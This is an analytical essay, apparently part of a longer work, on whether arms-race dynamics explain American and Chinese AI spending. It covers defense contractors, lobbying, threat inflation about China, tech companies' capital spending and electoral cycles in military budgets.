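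The argument that vested interests drive up arms spending does not depend on a conspiracy. An officer wants a better bomber, a company wants the order and a senator wants the jobs, and each gains by supporting the others, even if all of them are sincere. The company also knows more than anyone else about what the weapon will cost and what it can do, so officials depend on the seller for much of the information they use to judge the sale. Defenders of the industry often answered the cruder charge of conspiracy instead. The Air & Space Forces Association's *What Military-Industrial Complex?* (1988) dismissed the "conspiratorial" complex as one of the great myths of modern times, though the association speaks for the Air Force and is hardly neutral.

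People still disagree about how much these interests explain. *The US Defense Industrial Base*, from the Washington defense think tank CSBA, argues that a permanent arms industry became more or less unavoidable after the Cold War began and North Korea invaded the South. *Cold War Resartus*, from the Alicia Patterson Foundation, disputes that the industry grew only in response to the Soviet threat. It cites statements the industry's founders made before the Cold War, beginning with a 1943 speech by Lockheed's chairman.

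The end of the Cold War was a harder test of contractors' influence. American spending on weapons fell by more than half in real terms, and five of Kurth's seven companies sold or merged their military aircraft businesses. Dunlap (2011), in *The Military-Industrial Complex*, concluded that Eisenhower's fears had not come true and that the military-industrial complex was in decline. Vested interests evidently could not keep spending up once the Soviet Union was gone, but they did influence how the government spent the remaining money. In the 1990s the Pentagon ordered a third Seawolf submarine, a class designed to fight the Soviet navy, and said openly that it wanted to keep a shipyard working until the next design was ready.

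### AI companies as military suppliers

The economists Dunne and Sköns (2021) suggested in *New technology and the U.S. military industrial complex* that commercial technology companies moving into military work could be a fundamental change in the American arms industry. The AI laboratories made that move quickly. In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon's AI office gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That is little money for companies of this size. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, so the full amount, if paid in one year, would have added about 1.5 percent.

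Palantir and Anduril depend much more on government. Palantir, which makes the main software for Project Maven, earned more than half its 2024 revenue from governments. In August 2025 the Army combined 75 Palantir contracts into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Anduril makes drones and other autonomous weapons and sells almost entirely to armed forces and security agencies. In 2025 it won a $642 million contract to protect Marine Corps bases from drones and took over Microsoft's headset program, which the Army had once valued at up to $22 billion. The two Army figures are ceilings, and the Army may spend far less.

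The companies' lobbying grew quickly from a low base. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, up from about $1.8 million and $0.7 million respectively in 2024. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, went from $640,000 to about $5 million. Meta, which had a large Washington operation long before the AI boom, reported about $26 million. Companies have until January 2027 to file their last reports for 2026. The totals are a poor measure of pressure for military spending because they include lobbying on copyright, energy permits and other subjects, and the forms do not show how much a company spent on each subject or which side it took.

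People also move between the companies and the government. Mike Gallagher, who had chaired the House committee on competition with China, left Congress in 2024 and went to run Palantir's defense business. Michael Obadal went from Anduril to the second-highest civilian post in the Army. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board, and in June 2025 the Army commissioned executives from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI as part-time lieutenant colonels. These moves give companies access to officials and probably help both groups see problems the same way. They are weaker evidence that anyone changed their views for money. Gallagher, for example, had called for a tougher policy on China for years before Palantir hired him.

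### Is there a follow-on contract in AI?

The follow-on imperative depends on a supplier having little other work when a government contract ends. An AI laboratory's engineers and data centers can immediately serve paying civilian customers, so the Pentagon has no reason to invent work for them. Anthropic showed how little a laboratory may need government business when it refused in early 2026 to drop its limits on the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply chain risk, which officials would have been slower to do if they had feared losing a scarce production line.

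Palantir is a closer match, but for another reason. Once an army has loaded its data into one company's software and trained thousands of people to use it, changing supplier is expensive, so the next contract is likely to go to the same company. This would happen even if Palantir had all the civilian work it could handle.

Anduril is the best candidate for Kurth's follow-on imperative because it is becoming a manufacturer. In 2025 it set out to build a large weapons factory in Ohio that would employ about 4,000 people. A drone factory without orders is in much the same position as the aircraft plants Kurth described. When the Senate Appropriations Committee called for steady funding, it was in effect arguing for follow-on contracts. But the first large orders are too recent to have run out. If the imperative applies, new orders should arrive as the old ones end, whether or not China is buying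 more drones.

Intel is the only company in the AI supply chain that the U.S. government has clearly rescued so far. The chipmaker was losing money and had fallen behind its Taiwanese competitor in making advanced chips when the government took a stake of about 10 percent in August 2025. Kurth's theory fits this rescue well, but so does a strategic explanation, since the United States would have had few other sources of advanced chips if China had cut off Taiwan. The AI laboratories have had no such help. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief suggested that a federal guarantee could make it cheaper to finance chips. Critics objected loudly, and the company withdrew the idea within a day or so. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout.

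### Threat inflation

A company can gain from a rivalry without receiving a contract if officials see its industry as a national asset. The company then has a reason to make the rival sound formidable. Describing a rival as more dangerous than the evidence supports is called threat inflation, and the classic American case is the "missile gap". In the late 1950s the Air Force and many politicians expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years, and they called for more American missiles. By September 1961 American intelligence had concluded from satellite photographs that the Soviets had between 10 and 25 launchers.

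The most influential official warning about Chinese AI came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. Its chairman was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and its vice chairman was Robert Work, who had set up Project Maven. The other members included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, all of which sold computing services to the government. In its final report, in 2021, the commission predicted that the United States would probably lose its lead in AI to China within a decade unless it acted. Its recommendations included doubling the government's non-military spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026.

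Schmidt had a financial interest in AI. CNBC reported in 2022 that he kept investing in AI companies while he led the commission. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* adds that he later funded a think tank to continue the commission's work and founded a company to make attack drones for Ukraine. The article is an opinion piece from a magazine that favors military restraint, but these facts are on the public record. The commission affected budgets less than its reputation suggests, since federal spending on non-military AI research has stayed far below $32 billion.

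The companies have used the same warning about China to ask for less regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reviews the advice they sent the White House in March 2025. OpenAI described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and complained that state AI laws could weaken national security. Google cited global competition and asked the federal government to override state laws on the most advanced models. Anthropic, which also warned about Chinese progress, wanted the government to be able to test powerful systems for security risks and to remove obstacles to building power supplies and deploying AI. The argument is older than the AI boom. Abiri points to 2018 notes for Mark Zuckerberg in which his staff wrote that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

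Lobbyists seem to think that invoking China works. The investor Marc Andreessen has said that officials who favor regulating AI change their tone when he brings up China, Responsible Statecraft reports. According to the same article, Meta has given more than $85 million to the American Edge Project. That group called AI regulation "pro-China legislation" in paid advertisements.

The evidence is mixed for Abiri's view that the appeal to national security is nearly irresistible. President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI safeguards in January 2025, two months before the companies sent in their advice, so that advice cannot have caused the decision. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although the ban's supporters had said the country needed it to beat China. In December Trump issued an executive order against the state laws. This suggests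 that the argument is most effective with officials who already agree with it.

China has people in a similar position. Abiri quotes the computer scientist Gao Wen, who called AI the "strategic commanding height" in competition among major powers in the *People's Daily*. Gao directs a state-backed laboratory in Shenzhen that runs large computing systems, so he too was recommending the kind of spending his own institution receives. Abiri also suggests that competitive pressure helps explain why Beijing dropped a general licensing requirement from its 2023 rules for generative AI. But he has to infer motives from public statements and successive drafts of the rules, because Chinese officials deliberate in private.

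### When a useful claim is also true

A claim can benefit the person who makes it and still be accurate. Shipbuilders in 1909 were right that Germany was building dreadnoughts. Abiri himself reports that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese AI systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Schmidt's commission had warned of something like this four years earlier, and a reader who dismissed the warning because of Schmidt's investments would have been wrong to do so.

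A company's motives are therefore weak evidence of whether its claims about a threat are true. Independent measurement is better evidence, as it was in 1961. It also helps to know whether people who would gain nothing from the claim, or would lose by it, agree. Private documents, like those historians had for Tirpitz and Bülow, can show whether executives believed what they told Congress. Another test is whether a company's recommendation changes when the facts do. If it calls for lighter regulation because China might catch up, and later because China has caught up, its argument depends little on the size of the threat.

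Even a real threat may not justify the policy proposed in response. Abiri accepts that AI raises security problems but questions whether deregulation would help with them. Deregulation would have to produce a lasting lead, and he argues that leads in AI disappear within months because the technology spreads so easily. On this view, the narrowing gap between the United States and China confirms that China is a serious competitor, but it also weakens the case for giving up safeguards to stay ahead.

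Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at the University of Cambridge, saw little evidence in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that Chinese leaders were racing toward superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, as some American companies were. He worried that talk of a race could start one. But *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him calling it plausible that AI will at some point allow the leader to keep its advantage indefinitely. That would require AI to speed up AI research, and the leader to hold or widen its advantage from then on. If those conditions are met, Abiri's evidence from 2024 and 2025 will be a poor guide to how long a lead lasts. The case for racing therefore depends heavily on a technical forecast, and the companies that make the forecast are also best placed to judge it.

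### Companies that lobby against the rivalry

A company's warnings are more convincing when acting on them costs it money. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies with majority Chinese ownership, and reportedly expected to lose revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars as a result. Its support for limits on chip exports is weaker evidence, because Anthropic does not sell chips and the limits hold back its Chinese competitors.

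Nvidia, which sells chips, has lobbied against limits on selling them to China. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped it from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier export limits, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, raised the matter with Trump in person. By August the administration had agreed to allow the sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue, and in December it agreed to let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip for 25 percent. Nvidia also opposed a bill that would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones, and Congress left it out of that year's defense act.

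Huang also invoked the rivalry, arguing that export limits would push Chinese developers toward Huawei's chips and that the United States would do better to keep them dependent on American technology. In November 2025 he told the *Financial Times* that China was going to win the AI race, a remark he soon softened. Anthropic and Nvidia were both advising Washington on how to beat China, but they recommended opposite policies, each of which suited the company's own business.

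Other companies have had similar conflicts. Microsoft objected in early 2025 to a rule that would have limited exports of AI chips to friendly countries such as Poland and Switzerland. In China, regulators told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies in September 2025 to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips, which some of them had planned to order in large numbers.

Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, expect such clashes. They argue that private companies innovate mainly where they see business opportunities, and that geopolitical pressure matters less. Sometimes the best opportunity is in the rival country, whereas an arms maker of Kurth's day could not sell bombers to the Soviet Union.

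## Commercial rivalry as a cause of private AI spending

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent) plan combined capital expenditure of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. That is about twelve times the $58.5 billion that the Pentagon requested for AI and military networks for fiscal year 2027. How much of American AI investment is a response to China therefore depends mainly on why these companies are spending so much.

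### What the companies are spending

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compiles the 2026 plans below from what the companies told investors. The 2025 figures come from the companies' own results.

| Company | 2025 ($ billion) | 2026 plan, as of January | 2026 plan, as of October | Increase over 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 131 | 200 | 220 | 68% |
| Alphabet | 91 | 175–185 | 195–205 | about 120% |
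| Microsoft | 118 | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 | 44% |
| Meta | 72 | 115–135 | 135–145 | about 95% |
| Total | 412 | 640 or more | 720–740 | about 77% |

Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so its 2025 figure is the sum of four calendar quarters. Some of this money has little to do with AI. Amazon's total, for example, includes warehouses. Its cloud business, which rents computing to other companies, accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter of 2026. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027.

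Chinese companies publish fewer forecasts, so their quarterly accounts are a better guide.

| Company | April–September 2025 (billion yuan) | April–September 2026 (billion yuan) | 2026 figure in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 70 | 118 | $18 billion |
| Tencent | 32 | 134 | $20 billion |

Tencent's spending in the third quarter was more than six times what it had been a year earlier, according to Eastmoney's *资本开支814亿、同比增527%* (2026). That comparison exaggerates the trend, because Tencent spent unusually little in late 2025, when it said chips were in short supply. Alibaba plans to invest more than 380 billion yuan in AI and cloud computing over three years. Rao (2026) notes in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* that this is more than it spent on them in the previous ten years.

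ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, does not publish accounts. *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the company raised its 2026 budget by at least 25 percent. If it started from the 160 billion yuan that the *Financial Times* reported in December 2025, the new budget is at least 200 billion yuan, or about $30 billion. The newspaper put ByteDance's 2025 spending at about 150 billion yuan.

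In the third quarter, Amazon alone spent about four times as much as Alibaba and Tencent together. Stan (2026) reports in *China's AI financing gap* that the research firm Rhodium Group puts the whole Chinese build-out at 15 to 20 percent of the American level.

### Customers and capital

The simplest reason to build a data center is that customers will pay to use it. Google's cloud revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $30.7 billion, 103 percent more than a year earlier (Huamani, 2026, *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*). Amazon expects its cloud business to grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028. In March, S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) described demand for AI computing as greater than supply, although analysts could not yet trace appreciable returns to the investment.

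Some of this demand depends on investment by the companies that sell the computing. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, and the laboratories spend much of their money on computing from these investors. Alibaba and Tencent likewise back several Chinese laboratories. If investors stopped funding the laboratories, part of the customer demand would disappear. Higher spending also doesn't always mean more computing. TechInsights' *Hyperscaler Earnings Takeaways Q1 2026* (2026) attributes part of the rise to shortages, especially of memory chips, which forced companies to raise their budgets.

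Companies also need the money to build. For years American companies could pay from profits, without having to persuade a bank or a legislature. But the four companies' free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the following year. They have turned increasingly to outside capital, and lenders have been willing to provide it. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in a single offering in October 2025. Shareholders have become more doubtful. Alphabet's shares fell more than 10 percent in after-hours trading when it reported its results in October 2026, though slower advertising growth also worried shareholders.

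Capital is much scarcer in China. Private investment in AI there was $12.4 billion in 2025, compared with $285.9 billion in the United States. DeepSeek's founder has said that his company cannot afford to train the largest models. Rhodium expects 13 listed Chinese companies to spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025, while revenue from their AI laboratories covers less than 8 percent of that spending. Logan Wright, a partner at Rhodium, thinks that in the long run a lack of finance will probably limit Chinese AI more than American export controls do.

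An earlier Chinese article, discussed in ChinAI's *The AI Deflation of China's Tech Giants*, went further and called the export controls an "excuse" for low spending. It argued that few people in China were using AI, so returns were low and companies had little reason to invest. The sharp rise in spending in 2026 suggests low use is no longer the main obstacle. Alibaba sold HK$80 billion of new shares in August to pay for AI, and its free cash flow was negative from July to September, which supports Wright's view. But Tencent was highly profitable in 2025 and still spent little, so chips must have mattered too.

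Churchill's Admiralty set its program as a ratio to Germany's. A company that spends what its customers and lenders will support behaves differently. Chinese companies do follow the American boom in one respect. Global Neighbours' *China’s Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever* argues that high American valuations have changed what investors in China expect and made them readier to pay for AI companies that might become very large. This link between the two countries is real, but it comes from the hope of similar profits and would exist even if the countries were friendly.

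### Two companies that overbuild

Companies also spend because they fear losing customers to each other. Suppose companies A and B are the only sellers of AI services in a country with no foreign competitors. Over the life of their data centers, the two companies will earn a combined $100 billion before construction costs. A small building program costs $20 billion, a large one costs $40 billion, and two small programs would be enough to serve every customer. If both companies build the same amount, they split the market equally. If only one builds large, it can offer a faster and more capable service, and it takes 80 percent of the market.

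| Profit in $ billion | B builds small | B builds large |
|---|---|---|
| A builds small | A 30, B 30 | A 0, B 40 |
| A builds large | A 40, B 0 | A 10, B 10 |

If B builds small, A makes $40 billion by building large and $30 billion by building small. If B builds large, A makes $10 billion by building large and nothing by building small. A therefore does better with the large program whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both build large and make $10 billion each, when they would each have made $30 billion if both had built small. Together they spend $40 billion more than they needed to serve the market. Neither can rely on the other to hold back, and an agreement between them to do so would probably break competition law.

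The example assumes that the market stays the same size. If the large programs attracted new customers and raised the total to $140 billion, each company would make 70 − 40 = $30 billion, as much as if both had held back. If the market grew beyond that, the large programs would no longer be excessive. The growth in cloud revenue is evidence that the real market is expanding, but whether it has expanded enough won't be clear for several years.

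Chinese commentators describe this kind of competition among Chinese companies. The Huxiu column *阿里+腾讯，一个季度在AI上砸了1000亿* (2026) argues that only Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can still afford to work on every part of AI, from data centers to consumer apps. It calls their contest an arms race and predicts that whichever company cuts back first will fall behind. Tencent also measures itself against domestic competitors. It told shareholders in *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三個月及九個月業績公佈* (2026) that its new model ranked first among Chinese models on one test and that its WorkBuddy assistant was the most heavily used AI product in China. American investors often think in similar terms. In October a fund manager told Huamani that Alphabet could start "taking the lead from Microsoft" in the AI race.

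Uncertainty about demand can add to the pressure when building too little costs more than building too much. Let O be what a company loses by building a data center it turns out not to need, and U the profit it gives up by lacking one that it does need. If p is the probability that customers will need the data center, the company should build when

p × U > (1 − p) × O, or equivalently p > O / (O + U)

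If O is $10 billion and U is $40 billion, the company should build the data center whenever the chance of needing it is above 20 percent, even if the company probably won't need it.

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Alphabet, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much, because Alphabet could find other uses for any surplus. Chinese companies may be even better able to absorb a surplus. Analysts at the bank Jefferies, cited in JRJ's *中国云厂商资本开支转向智能算力* (2026), point out that Alibaba and Tencent can use spare computing to improve their advertising and shopping recommendations. But about 65 percent of Alphabet's recent spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, so a surplus of them will not keep its value for long.

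The sum U is very large for anyone who thinks that the leader in AI will be impossible to catch. Amadori and colleagues quote an early Anthropic pitch to investors, in which the company predicted that those with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". An investor who believed this would want to fund almost any plausible attempt to be first, whether the feared winner was in San Francisco or Beijing.

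### What executives tell investors

There seems to be no published count of how often executives mention China on earnings calls, where they explain each quarter's results to investors. The available counts cover other words. Molla, in *Big Tech's big AI love affair*, counted 39 mentions of "AI" on one Amazon call, and Fitzgerald found no mention of "superintelligence" on Amazon's or Alphabet's October 2026 calls.

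A small sample of the reasons companies gave for their spending in 2026 provides a rough answer. It consists of published passages from Alphabet's February earnings call, the October calls of Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, and Alibaba's November results.

Alphabet said in its *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, held in February, that it was investing "to meet customer demand" and to benefit from new opportunities. Amazon's managers described the growth of its cloud business as a "once in a lifetime opportunity". Meta argued that Muse, its AI system, would become very profitable as it became cheaper to run. None of the three American companies mentioned China in these statements.

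These passages are too short to show how often China comes up in whole calls, and there are exceptions. In January 2025, just after DeepSeek released a successful model, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that it was important for America's national advantage that the world's open-source AI standard be American. Meta also reports China as a source of revenue in its annual reports, with exporters and other advertisers there bringing in about $18 billion in 2024.

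The United States is more prominent in Alibaba's explanations, but as an obstacle. The company attributed its higher spending to customer demand, more expensive chip components and the extra processors it needed for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, then told investors that new export controls on computing would affect its products in 2027. He said Alibaba might lower its long-term targets for computing and its total investment because of changes in such policies around the world. Tencent also warned that the American restrictions would slow its growth in AI. If a simple action-reaction explanation were right, hostile American moves should make Chinese companies spend more, but Wu was preparing investors for lower spending.

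Executives make a different argument to politicians than to shareholders. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the US Senate's hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, found that industry representatives frequently appealed to competition and hostility between countries. Such appeals are likely to persuade senators, who care about national security. Shareholders care about profits, so an executive who did want to beat China would have little reason to tell them.

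Still, statements to investors are better evidence of companies' motives than warnings to senators. Executives can face lawsuits if they mislead shareholders about why they are spending billions, while a senator who hears an exaggerated warning has no similar remedy. Shareholders can also check the stated reasons against later results. Wu, for example, has said that Alibaba can recover its investment in AI computing within three years. Profit was probably a sufficient reason for most of the spending, whatever else the executives believed.

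### State help that depends on the rival

One objection is that private companies could not build on this scale without the government, and the government often helps them because of China. In April 2025 the Trump administration exempted computers and many chips from its new tariffs. In July it published its AI plan, titled *Winning the Race*, and ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centers. In November the Department of Energy lent $1 billion for the restart of a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which will supply power for Microsoft's data centers. Limits on exports to China may also leave more of the scarce chips for American companies. If the government gave this help only because of China, some of the private spending is rival-dependent even though the companies want only profits.

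This argument is correct in principle. The share of private spending it covers is the fraction that would not have happened without state help, multiplied by the fraction of that help that the government would not have given without the rival. If a tenth of the spending depended on state help, and half of that help depended on China, the share would be 5 percent. If the fractions were three-tenths and two-thirds, it would be 20 percent.

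The timing suggests that the first fraction is fairly small in the United States. By Fitzgerald's figures, the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, before any of these measures. Microsoft agreed to buy the power from Three Mile Island in September 2024, fourteen months before the government's loan, so the loan made an existing commercial project cheaper. The tariff exemption removed a cost the same administration had just created, and it can hardly have caused investment that was already under way.

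The objection is stronger for permits and power, because some companies have more money than places to spend it. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan from $175 billion to $170 billion because other companies were late in delivering data center capacity. Faster permits and new power lines could raise spending where such delays are the main limit. They are likely to matter more as the easiest sites fill up, so the first fraction may grow.

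The second fraction is also well below one. American states gave tax breaks to data centers long before the rivalry over AI, mostly to compete with each other for investment, and a president who wants economic growth has reason to approve power plants even without a threat from China. The evidence supports the lower of the two examples. Government help probably makes several percent of American private spending rival-dependent. Supporting a figure as high as a fifth would require much stronger evidence that companies would have canceled projects without that help.

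In China, the causes of AI spending differ between data centers and the chips inside them. MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* finds that the government gives its heaviest support to the chip industry, and that it made "independent and controllable" AI a key objective as it faced American export controls. Some local governments have cut electricity bills for data centers that use Chinese chips, which tend to need more power. Much of this support for Chinese chips would not exist without the rivalry with the United States.

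Geopolitical rivalry affects the big Chinese internet companies mainly by changing what they buy. According to Feng, ByteDance gave domestic chips a larger share of its 2026 budget to reduce its geopolitical risk and follow Beijing's wishes. In December 2026, TechNode's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly shift AI chip budgets to domestic suppliers* (2026) described all three companies as moving part of their planned 2027 spending on Nvidia's chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives. That money was already in their budgets. The rivalry changed which suppliers would receive it, and that matters greatly to Chinese chipmakers deciding whether to build another factory.

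## Elections, jobs and economic growth

In the United States, the politicians who decide on military budgets, tax breaks and building permits have to win elections. This gives them reasons to support an arms buildup that are largely unrelated to a rival's behavior. Military spending can lift the economy just before people vote, and a contract can win votes in the district where the work is done. A candidate can also gain by accusing an opponent of leaving the country weak. China has no competitive elections, but its local officials have career reasons to promote investment.

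### Fighters for Taiwan and St. Louis

In September 1992, two months before an election he was expected to lose, President George H. W. Bush visited a General Dynamics factory in Fort Worth, Texas, where the company had recently announced thousands of layoffs. Bush told the workers that he would let Taiwan buy 150 of their F-16 fighters, a sale that American presidents had refused for a decade. Nine days later, at the McDonnell Douglas plant in St. Louis, he approved the sale of 72 F-15s to Saudi Arabia. Bush won Texas in the November election but lost Missouri, the state where the McDonnell Douglas plant was located.

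There was also a strategic case for the Taiwan sale. China had just bought advanced fighters from Russia, which helps explain why Taiwan needed new aircraft. But the election better explains why Bush agreed to the sale that September and why he announced it in a factory.

Contractors can build this kind of support into a program. Rockwell spread the work on the B-1 bomber among suppliers in 48 states, so almost every senator had constituents who depended on it. Members of Congress also protected military bases so reliably that in 1988 they let an independent commission choose which ones to close, and allowed themselves only a vote on the whole list. But local jobs do more to sustain a program than to start one. The Air Force, for example, had wanted a new bomber long before Rockwell had suppliers to mobilize.

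### The missile gap as a campaign issue

The "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead in long-range missiles, shows how accusing a government of military weakness can lead to an arms buildup. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, and Americans realized that the same kind of rocket could carry a warhead across an ocean. In August 1958 Senator John F. Kennedy warned the Senate of a coming missile gap, and he raised it again in his 1960 presidential campaign. The historian Christopher Preble has argued that the issue also appealed to voters for economic reasons, because President Eisenhower's limits on military spending had led to job losses in some of the places where Kennedy needed votes.

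Eisenhower doubted that the missile gap existed. American spy planes had found few missiles, but they had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and he did not want to reveal the findings. His vice president, Richard Nixon, was running against Kennedy and could not easily refute him. Under pressure from Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York, Nixon agreed to a statement calling for more defense spending. By autumn both candidates were promising to do more than Eisenhower.

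Kennedy won by about 113,000 votes out of almost 69 million, so any issue that moved a few votes could have decided the result. In February 1961 McNamara, his new defense secretary, told reporters that there was no missile gap, and the White House disowned the remark. In March Kennedy asked Congress for more missile submarines and for the capacity to build Minuteman missiles twice as fast. The buildup continued even after satellite evidence settled the argument about the gap that September.

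According to the journalist David Halberstam, White House advisers thought 450 Minuteman missiles would do the same job as the 950 McNamara was proposing. McNamara agreed, but told Kennedy that 950 was the smallest number he could take to Congress without being "murdered". If Halberstam's account is right, about half the force was suboptimal arming in Glaser's sense. But the United States also had real security concerns, including a crisis over Berlin in the summer of 1961, and it might have wanted a margin if it expected the Soviet Union to build more missiles later.

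### Does military spending rise before elections?

Miroslav Nincic and Thomas Cusack tested for an electoral cycle in 1979, using American military spending from 1948 to 1976. They wanted to know whether domestic politics and economics could account for its ups and downs, which most arms race models attributed to the Soviet Union. In simplified form, their explanation looks like this:

M(t) = a + b × M(t−1) + c × W(t) + d × D(t) + e × E(t)

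M(t) is military spending in year t, and M(t−1) is spending the year before, which captures the budgetary habits described earlier. W is the cost of fighting a war, D is the state of demand in the rest of the economy, and E is the point in the four-year presidential cycle. The researchers estimate the numbers a to e from the data. If e is positive, spending is higher as an election approaches than we would expect from past budgets, war and the economy.

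Nincic and Cusack found that US military spending rose in the two years before a presidential election and fell back afterward. It also rose in wartime, and governments seemed to use it to support the economy when private demand was weak. Their model closely fit actual spending without any term for Soviet forces.

In 1986 Gary Zuk and Nancy Woodbury looked for the same pattern in five major kinds of defense spending, examining each separately, and found essentially no support for a two-year or four-year cycle. War and relations with the Soviet Union explained most of the irregular movement in American budgets since 1945.

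Later work on other countries found cuts in military spending before elections. Bove, Efthyvoulou and Navas (2017), in *Political cycles in public expenditure*, compared 22 wealthy democracies from 1988 to 2009. As elections approached, governments moved money from the military to social programs. The shift was larger when the researchers excluded countries heavily involved in conflicts. They argue that most voters in peacetime care more about pensions and health care than about weapons, so incumbents cut military spending to show that they share those priorities. During a war, voters value defense more, so the same cut would win incumbents less support.

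### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement about the United States comes from having so few elections to study. Only eight presidential elections took place from 1948 to 1976, and two of them came at the end of steep wartime increases in military spending, from 1950 to 1952 for Korea and from 1966 to 1968 for Vietnam. Nincic and Cusack allowed for war, but with so few cases, a small error in measuring its effects could look like an electoral cycle. Zuk and Woodbury also took account of relations with Moscow, which could have raised or lowered budgets in the same years.

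The results also depend on whether researchers count contract awards or annual spending. A president can bring forward a contract by a few months, but the military then spends the money over several years, and its pay and pensions hardly change from one year to the next. Kenneth Mayer, who studied American contract awards in the 1990s, did find more of them shortly before elections. His finding is compatible with Zuk and Woodbury's, because officials can change the date of an award without changing the annual total.

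Klomp and de Haan (2024) offer another explanation for the differences between countries in *Do Elections Cause Military Spending to Go Up or Down*. They argue that a government with a large arms industry can create jobs by buying weapons, while one that imports them mostly creates jobs abroad. They studied 93 democracies from 1980 to 2018, using a statistical method that sorted the data into four groups based on factors such as arms exports, regional conflicts and public attitudes to the military, and estimated the effect of elections in each group.

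| Arms industry | Security threats | Change in military spending before an election |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Serious | 2.2% rise |
| Large | Few | 4.1% rise |
| Small | Serious | 1.9% fall, too uncertain to distinguish from no change |
| Small | Few | 2.2% fall |

A study that looks for a single effect across all these countries may find none, because the rises and falls cancel out. When Klomp and de Haan applied more conventional methods to their own data, they found no significant effect. This supports their explanation, but it also means their result depends heavily on how the method sorted the countries. The evidence is fairly weak for the group in the first row of the table, which contains most of the major military powers.

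A 2 percent rise in an American military budget of $900 billion would be worth about $18 billion, but it would not be an arms buildup if the government reversed it after the election. An electoral cycle by itself explains the timing of spending better than its growth over decades. The missile gap had a longer effect because Kennedy's missiles remained deployed after the election.

### Claiming credit for the AI boom

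Elections seem to have had little influence on the timing of American military AI spending. The months before the November 2026 midterms would have been a good time to win votes with new spending, but Congress did not approve the extra $53.6 billion that the Pentagon wanted for autonomous weapons. Few voters work in drone factories yet, so members had little to gain from approving it.

Subsidies for chip factories fit the electoral explanation better. In March 2024, eight months before a presidential election, President Biden went to Intel's site in Chandler, Arizona, to announce a proposed grant of up to $8.5 billion. Arizona had given him one of his narrowest victories in 2020. Biden chose when to visit, but Intel had chosen the location itself and had been making chips there for more than forty years.

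Most AI investment is private, so presidents cannot schedule it for an election year, but they can still benefit from it. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up 4 percent of the American economy in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 percent of its growth. He estimated that without this investment, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1 percent.

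That figure probably overstates how much the economy depended on data centers. When a company imports equipment, statisticians count the purchase as investment and then subtract it as an import. If a data center costs $10 billion and $6 billion of that goes on foreign chips and servers, building it adds $4 billion to American output, although investment rises by the full $10 billion. Furman's calculation counted investment without subtracting imports. He also pointed out that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower, which would have helped other industries grow.

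Even so, any president would have good reason to protect an industry that was supplying so much of the country's economic growth, whether or not China had an AI industry. In July 2025 President Trump attended a meeting in Pittsburgh where companies promised to invest more than $90 billion in energy and AI in Pennsylvania, one of the closest states in the last three presidential elections. Politicians of both parties tend to describe such projects as a way to bring jobs to the state and to beat China, though the jobs alone would be enough reason for most governors to support them.

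### States that bid against each other

State governments pursue data centers mainly through tax breaks. In Texas, the cost of the sales tax exemption for data centers is approaching a projected $3.3 billion, according to research by the campaign group Good Jobs First cited in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). A governor who refuses to offer such an exemption risks losing projects to a neighboring state that offers one, so no state gains by stopping alone, even though all of them might collect more tax if they agreed to stop.

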